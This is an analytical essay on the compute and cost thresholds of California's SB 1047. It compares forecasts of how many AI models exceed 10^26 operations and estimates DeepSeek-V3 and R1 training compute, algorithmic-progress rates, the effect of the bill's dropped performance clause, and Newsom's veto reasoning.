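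Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives counts that are hard to accept. It states that no current model met the threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above the training runs of the day. But Epoch AI's estimate puts even GPT-4, from 2023, within a factor of five of the threshold, and every available estimate puts Grok 3 above it. Brookings also says the law applied to about five to eight companies, including Microsoft and Meta. A company is a large frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model that meets the threshold, so if no model did, few or no companies could have qualified. The figure of five to eight looks more like a count of AI companies with enough revenue.

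### How the two forecasts work

Epoch AI also forecasts how many models would exceed 10^26 operations in later years, as do Kumar and Manning. Epoch AI starts from the largest training run and works down to smaller ones. Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI and divide it among models.

Epoch AI's forecast has six inputs. Three of them give the size of the largest run each year: how much a developer invests in the hardware, how much computing a dollar of hardware buys, and how long the run lasts. At the start of 2025, Epoch AI puts investment at about $3 billion, an H100 with its share of the server and network at $24,000 to $48,000, and the run at 100 days. With a price of $36,000 per chip, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. At 40 percent utilisation:

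83,000 chips × 100 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 40% = 2.8 × 10^26 operations

This is close to the lower estimate for Grok 3. In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment then roughly triples each year and the largest run grows 4.6-fold.

The remaining inputs determine how many other models are large. They are the total number of notable models each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of model sizes, in which a few models are close to the largest and many are much smaller. For each year, the forecast draws a set of models at random from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

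Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to make a conservative and an aggressive scenario. In the conservative scenario, investment stops growing once developers have finished the clusters already under construction, and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. In the aggressive scenario, a single cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030, and more than 50 models a year come that close. Epoch AI first assumed $2 trillion but lowered the figure after finding that the training runs would need more electricity than the world was likely to have available for AI.

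Kumar and Manning assume that the compute used for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the next two years. They assume the largest model uses between 5 and 50 percent of that training compute. They divide the rest among the other models using a pattern from 2017 to 2023, when a group of models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total.

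Their method can be approximated with a short formula. If s is the largest model's share of the year's training compute, M is its size and T is the threshold, then:

new models above the threshold ≈ (1/s) × ln(M/T)

If the largest model takes 16 percent, the geometric middle of Kumar and Manning's range, and uses 3 × 10^26 operations, about seven new models exceed 10^26 that year, which matches their median for 2025. If the largest run becomes four times bigger, the formula gives about 16 new models, and after another fourfold increase about 24. Each fourfold increase adds roughly nine to the yearly number, which is why the total in their forecast rises faster each year but doesn't grow exponentially.

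The next table compares the cumulative totals above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI gives its figures for the start of each year, so the table lists them under the end of the previous year.

| End of year | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, low and high scenarios | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | – | 7 | 3–11 |
| 2026 | 30 | 10–80 | 24 | 12–38 |
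| 2027 | 80 | – | 47 | 27–81 |
| 2028 | – | – | 81 | 45–148 |
| 2029 | 235 | 61–528 | – | – |

The forecasts are close at first, then diverge. Both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their early agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The tests of their accuracy are also limited. When Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, it was off by five on average across four thresholds. An error of five is small for a total of 200 but large for a total of 10. Kumar and Manning found that their intervals contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but they had used data from those years to build the model.

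### What the forecasts would have missed under SB 1047

Neither forecast counts covered models as the bill defined them. Epoch AI counts a new model only if it involves a new training run, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, as one model. Kumar and Manning say they leave out versions that other companies adapt from existing models. SB 1047 would have counted some of these variants separately under its rules for fine-tuned models.

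SB 1047 set a lower threshold than European guidelines for treating a modified model as new. Epoch AI cites guidelines for the EU's AI Act that treat a modified model as distinct if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Grok 3, a third would be about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, five times SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold. If xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok 3 further with 4 × 10^25 operations, the two would have counted as separate models under the bill but as one model under the European guidelines.

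Neither forecast applies the $100 million cost trigger, which would have reduced the number of covered models as computing prices fell. Epoch AI expects computing per dollar of hardware to improve about 1.3-fold a year. If cloud prices per operation fell at that rate from late 2024, when 10^26 operations cost about $140 million in 16-bit arithmetic, $100 million would buy about 2.7 × 10^26 operations by the end of 2029. The law would then no longer have covered models trained with between 10^26 and 2.7 × 10^26 operations. Rental prices rose in 2026, which makes such a steady decline doubtful, but leaving out the cost trigger could still matter over several years.

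The forecasts also count only notable models, meaning those that are widely cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important. This makes little difference while 10^26 operations is near the frontier, because almost any model of that size is notable. It would matter more by 2030, when Epoch AI expects 10^26 to be an average size for a notable model. Epoch AI says that for thresholds far below the frontier, the true number of models could easily be four times its projection.

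All these totals assume that the compute threshold stays at 10^26, although SB 1047 would have let a state agency change it from 2027. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Their median estimate is then a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The agency could have kept its workload roughly constant this way, but it would have exempted models that the law would have covered a year or two earlier.

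### The forecasts against the record in late 2026

The table has three models that were covered or probably covered at the end of 2025, which puts the count at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval. The count would reach Epoch AI's median of ten only if every undecidable model were above the trigger. Even then, the total might be lower under Epoch AI's own rules, because GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 may all be further-trained versions of earlier models. Ten looks somewhat high, though nobody outside the companies can rule it out.

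An older projection in Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* had the top models passing 10^26 operations in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok 3 passed that mark during training in 2024, and GPT-4.5 probably did too. The projection was slightly early if models are counted by release date, since Grok 3 came out in February 2025.

The forecasts for 2026 are much harder to check, because their medians are 24 and 30 models by the end of the year and there is far too little public evidence to identify that many. In September 2026, Epoch AI knew of no training run larger than Grok 4, although it reported that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, more than six times Grok 4.

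Developers may have slowed the growth of their largest training runs, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, in which case the forecasts are probably too high. If the largest run of 2026 used only 5 × 10^26 operations, the formula above gives about ten new models for the year, compared with the 17 that Kumar and Manning's medians imply. Developers may instead have trained much larger models and kept the figures private.

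Lack of disclosure is at least part of the reason, because public estimates were already becoming scarce in 2025. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, and all eight are from OpenAI or Google. Most of the closed models of 2026 also lack a figure. Meta disclosed the parameter count and the number of training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, but not even the parameter count for Muse Spark. A count based only on known figures would suggest that large training runs almost stopped after Grok 4, which is very unlikely given how much computing capacity the companies have added.

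Disclosures under SB 53 have not shown how many models exceed its compute threshold. Anthropic's announcement of its framework names no model and gives no compute figure, and a company can be a frontier developer with one model above the threshold or with ten. The state would have had more information under SB 1047, because developers would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of releasing each covered model.

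## DeepSeek-V3 and the effect of algorithmic progress on coverage

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but SB 1047 would not have covered it because training it took only about a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold.

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models would have stayed below a fixed compute threshold. Published estimates of the annual reduction in operations range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

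### DeepSeek-V3's compute and cost

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both numbers that the counting formula needs. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Even counting all 671 billion parameters would give only 6.0 × 10^25, so V3 stays below the trigger either way.

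DeepSeek's hardware figures are consistent with this total. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Dividing the total by those hours gives an average of about 343 trillion operations a second per chip, somewhat less than the 400 trillion Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B.

Including later stages, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $2 each, or $5.576 million in total. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which SB 1047 almost certainly excluded too. Including them would probably not have brought V3 near the bill's cost threshold. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs account for roughly a tenth of spending on research and training compute at OpenAI and Z.ai. At that share, DeepSeek's research and training compute would have cost about $56 million.

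DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train because it needed few operations; its cost per operation was not especially low. At the same speed and price per GPU-hour, a training run of just over 10^26 operations would have cost about $162 million and met both the compute and cost triggers.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then built a reasoning model from V3's pre-trained base. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

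The training settings limit how much compute R1-Zero's reinforcement learning could have used. It ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, and twice that afterwards. The model therefore generated at most 211 billion tokens. If generation takes two operations per active parameter for each token and training takes six:

8 × (37 × 10^9) × (2.11 × 10^11) = 6.3 × 10^22 operations

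That is 2 percent of V3's pre-training compute. The formula understates the compute needed for very long answers, but even five times as much would have added only 10 percent to V3's total. R1 went through further stages, including two rounds of reinforcement learning, the second lasting 1,700 steps. Nothing in this recipe suggests a total near the compute trigger. R1 would not have been covered as a fine-tuned model either, because V3 was not a covered model.

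### Test scores against GPT-4.5 and Grok 3

GPT-4.5 probably used about 60 times as much training compute as V3, but it did not score higher on every test. On the science test GPQA, OpenAI reported 71.4 percent for GPT-4.5, while DeepSeek reported 59.1 percent for V3. On the math test AIME, V3 scored slightly higher, with 39.2 percent to GPT-4.5's 36.7. The companies' results are not fully comparable. For example, DeepSeek measured GPT-4o at 49.9 percent on GPQA, while OpenAI reported 53.6.

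V3 was weaker than GPT-4o at recalling facts, answering 24.9 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly compared with 38.2 percent. DeepSeek attributes this partly to using more of its training data for Chinese knowledge.

Some of V3's mathematical ability came from R1, because DeepSeek used answers from an internal version of R1 in V3's post-training. In a separate experiment on an older model, training on such answers raised the score on a mathematics test from 74.6 to 83.2 percent and doubled the average length of the model's answers.

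The best available comparison for Grok 3 is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten tests in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines this index with compute estimates and places Grok 3 between 45 and 50 points. The first model in its data to reach 40 points appeared on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 probably scored between 40 and 45. If so, Grok 3 scored at most 10 points more than R1 with about 140 times the training compute.

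A later pair of models shows an even larger difference in compute. Grok 4 scored at least 65 points in July 2025 with roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released less than three months later, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24. The bill would have covered Grok 4, but V3.2-Exp used less than 4 percent of the compute required for coverage.

These scores probably overstate how closely the smaller models matched the larger ones. A commenter on MIRI's post points out that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests. Reasoning models such as R1 also use more compute when they answer, which does not count towards training compute.

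### How long a capability would have stayed covered

Suppose that a capability first takes C operations to train, and that methods improve g-fold each year. After t years, the compute needed is:

C / g^t

The time until a developer can reach the same capability with a smaller amount of compute, D, is:

t = ln(C / D) / ln(g)

A capability that first takes exactly 10^26 operations therefore falls outside the law as soon as methods improve. One that takes more stays covered until better methods bring the requirement below 10^26. The next table shows how many months that takes at five rates of progress. Its middle column starts from 4.6 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

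| Annual improvement | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From Grok 3's compute to 10^26 | From 10^26 to DeepSeek-V3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 17 | 37 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 10 | 23 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 4 | 10 |

At threefold progress, a developer could have matched Grok 3 without crossing the compute trigger by about July 2026, and at sixtyfold progress, by about July 2025. The formula assumes that the first developer used the best methods of the time. If that developer used more compute than it needed, others could match its model sooner.

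### Why the estimates differ

The estimate of roughly threefold comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That corresponds to a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

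This estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, though neither measures quite the same thing as this estimate: Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold estimate based on the falling prices of open models.

The sixfold estimate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

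capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with additional compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, they looked at three families of Llama models, since Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average, k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

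g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is sensitive to k, because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold annual improvement, while Llama 3.1 alone gives about a twentyfold improvement. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues (2025) were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's two estimates come from a more direct method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the post's author identified the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that weighted the scores by the author's judgement was about 60-fold.

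Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba also suggest rapid progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

But the method is imprecise. In the main analysis, the rates for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One reason is that the first model to reach a score may not have used compute efficiently. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, but about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored nearly 50 and had used less than a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Methods did not improve more than tenfold in a week, so xAI had probably used far more compute than the best methods required.

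A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B explained the high overall rates. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The estimates also differ because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. They may do so partly by training on the earlier model's outputs. Ho and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude such distilled models from their main estimate. In an appendix, they used a method much like MIRI's and found a median of about 10-fold, but they considered it less reliable.

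Catch-up is the more relevant measure for SB 1047, because the bill counted only the compute used to train the later model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That estimate seems reasonable, although it rests on judgement as much as measurement. At that rate, a capability that first needed 10^26 operations would need 10^25 a year later.

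Much of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained with the help of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Such savings require someone to have trained the larger model first.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formula C / g^t assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues instead that developers using the most compute have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers have gained far less.

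The evidence comes partly from training Transformers, the design behind modern language models, and older LSTMs at different scales. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trends to 10^23 operations and including some other improvements gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and data.

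However, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs. Applying the results to SB 1047 would mean extending them from 10^18 to 10^26, a factor of 100 million. The experiments also did not measure gains from better data or post-training, which made up much of DeepSeek's work on R1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates scale dependence with a deliberately extreme formula:

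capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. Better methods help only while A is less than T. After that, a developer needs more compute to benefit from them. As methods improve, the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls only until it reaches the square root of that capability. If that minimum were above 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would always cover models with that capability.

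The DeepSeek results suggest that any such minimum for the capabilities those tests measured was well below the trigger, though it could be higher for other capabilities.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If so, a law that gave them a reason to stay below 10^26 operations might have encouraged them to find better methods for smaller training runs. Models outside the law would then have gained more capabilities sooner.

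### Larger budgets and better methods

Larger computing budgets bring more models above SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the forecasts of model counts measure this increase. Better methods make the models that stay below the threshold more capable.

If algorithmic progress makes training g times more efficient each year, then after t years the best model just below the 10^26-operation threshold would match one trained with 10^26 × g^t operations using the original methods. After two years, that equals 9 × 10^26 operations if efficiency triples each year and 10^28 if it increases tenfold. The number of covered models could therefore grow every year while the strongest uncovered model also became more capable.

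Larger training runs would have given the state more time between the first covered model with a capability and the first uncovered one. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed tenfold each year, a developer could match a run the size of Grok 4's after about eight months while staying below the bill's compute threshold. If the largest run had grown to 3 × 10^27 operations by late 2026, as Epoch AI's fivefold annual trend would imply, matching it below the threshold would take about 18 months. The gap shrinks when a developer gets better results from less compute, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

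### The performance clause in the early draft

An early draft of SB 1047 could have covered capable models below the compute threshold. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, a model qualified if it used more than 10^26 operations or if developers could reasonably expect it to have "similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks".

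The performance test's coverage depended on whether it compared models with one trained in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the words "in 2024" had remained in the definition by mistake and that the bill's author had agreed to remove them. But thezvi's description of the June amendments paraphrased the previous clause as covering models similar to what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. The legislature may have put the year into the test in a later version.

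With the year included, the standard would have stayed fixed. We can estimate it roughly from the capability scores in Ho and colleagues (2025), which give GPT-4 a 1.60 and GPT-5 a 2.65. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Raising its compute to 10^26 would add 0.168 × ln(2.6), or 0.16, for a score of 1.93. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and was trained with about 2 × 10^26 operations. Halving its compute to about 10^26 would lower its score to 1.97.

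The standard would therefore have been about 1.95. The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it looks, because both compute estimates are uncertain and Epoch AI derived the one for GPT-4o from test scores.

Without the year, the clause could have meant a model trained with 10^26 operations using current methods. The standard would then have risen by about 0.3 a year, the improvement that Ho and colleagues (2025) attribute to better methods. The next table applies both readings to models from 2025, with the rising standard starting at 1.95 in mid-2024. The scores for reasoning models are from settings that let them reason at length.

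| Model | Estimated operations | Capability score | Rising standard at release | Caught with "in 2024" | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.29 | 2.12 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.22 | 2.15 | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | About 2 × 10^26 | 2.09 | 2.15 | Yes | Borderline |
| o3 | Below 6.3 × 10^25 | 2.51 | 2.19 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | 2.26 | 2.22 | Yes | Borderline |
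| GPT-5 | About 5 × 10^25 | 2.65 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4.5 would probably have qualified on compute alone. The performance clause would have made the most difference for OpenAI's reasoning models, which performed well for their training compute. DeepSeek-R1 would probably have qualified too, given how close its performance was to Grok 3's. DeepSeek-V3 would have been borderline.

The fixed standard could even have covered some models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 scores 2.28 and the smaller o1-mini scores 2.16, although probably neither came close to 10^26 operations. An October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97, almost exactly at the standard.

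These results depend on comparing reasoning models with a 10^26-operation model that does not reason at length. If "current methods" included reasoning, a model like GPT-5 but trained with 10^26 operations would presumably have scored higher than GPT-5. The clause without a date would then have covered far fewer models. The clause did not specify which comparison to make.

The two versions would have covered similar models in 2025 but would soon have diverged. After three and a half years, the gap between the standards would have been about as large as that between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The fixed standard would also have covered cheaper models each year. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, a developer could meet that standard after three years with 10^23 operations, costing roughly $140,000 at late-2024 prices. If it improved threefold a year, the same capability would still cost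 about $5 million. Removing "in 2024" would have kept the bill from gradually applying to small developers.

The early draft's exemption for models without hazardous capabilities might have applied to many of the models that the clause covered, but developers would have had to certify the exemption under penalty of perjury.

The June 2024 amendments removed the performance clause. In thezvi's interpretation, lobbying and exaggerated claims about the bill were to blame. There was also a practical case for the change, because the bill's first duties applied before training. At that point, developers can plan the number of operations and estimate their cost, but they cannot be sure how the finished model will perform.

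### Newsom's objection about smaller models

The DeepSeek results support part of the argument in Newsom's veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. They do not show that any DeepSeek model was dangerous, because general test scores do not measure the ability to cause a critical harm.

Supporters could reply that new capabilities appear first in the largest models, much as thezvi expected models below the cost trigger to follow bigger ones. If so, the law would have required safety testing when a dangerous capability first appeared, before smaller models could match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives this argument some support because it finds that the largest developers benefit most from new methods.

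The most capable models of late 2024 and 2025 were often not the largest. According to Ho and colleagues (2025), every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. These included o1 and o3, both probably below the compute trigger. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suggests that o1 reached Grok 3's performance tier first, plausibly with less compute. GPT-5 later outperformed GPT-4.5, also with less compute.

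Newsom's objection was stronger than the reply during that period, but it may weaken again if developers do enough reinforcement learning to bring their leading models back above 10^26 operations.

Under the California Legislature's final text of the bill, a developer with a covered model could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General that another of its models, even an uncovered one, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If GPT-4.5 was a covered model, OpenAI's employees could therefore have raised concerns about GPT-5, though OpenAI would not have had to assess GPT-5 before releasing it. DeepSeek's employees would have had no such protection.

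The estimates of algorithmic progress here all concern general language models, so they are little help in judging how much compute it takes to train a specialised model, such as a dangerous biology model. A performance clause based on common benchmarks might also have missed such a model, since the model could do poorly on most of them.

Newsom's objection showed that the bill was incomplete, but it could still have been useful. His claim about a "false sense of security" depends on whether the public and lawmakers would have treated the law as a complete solution or as a first step. Newsom wanted regulation to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, which SB 1047 did not do. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so much of his objection about size applies to that law too.

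### What the agency could have changed from 2027

If the Government Operations Agency had lowered the compute trigger in 2027 or later, the cost trigger would soon have determined which models were covered. At October 2026 rental prices for H100s and 40 percent utilisation, the cost trigger would have excluded any 16-bit training run of less than about 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

The agency could have extended the bill to some smaller models whose developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning, because that stage costs more per operation. With a threshold of 4 × 10^25 operations, the bill would probably have covered a model like GPT-5.

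Keeping a particular capability covered would have been much harder, because the agency would have had to divide the compute trigger by g each year. Even at threefold yearly progress, the trigger would have fallen to 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, far below the level at which the cost trigger became the limit on coverage.

The agency could not have restored the performance clause either. The California Legislature told it to keep the definition focused on models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, but let it change only the compute thresholds for initial training and fine-tuning. The first factor it had to consider was the compute used to train dangerous covered models, so evidence about dangerous models below the threshold would have had to come from other sources, such as comments by academics or companies.

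Only the legislature could have extended the law to a model as cheap as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. At late-2024 H100 prices, its 3.8 × 10^24 operations would cost about $5 million, a twentieth of the law's $100 million cost threshold.
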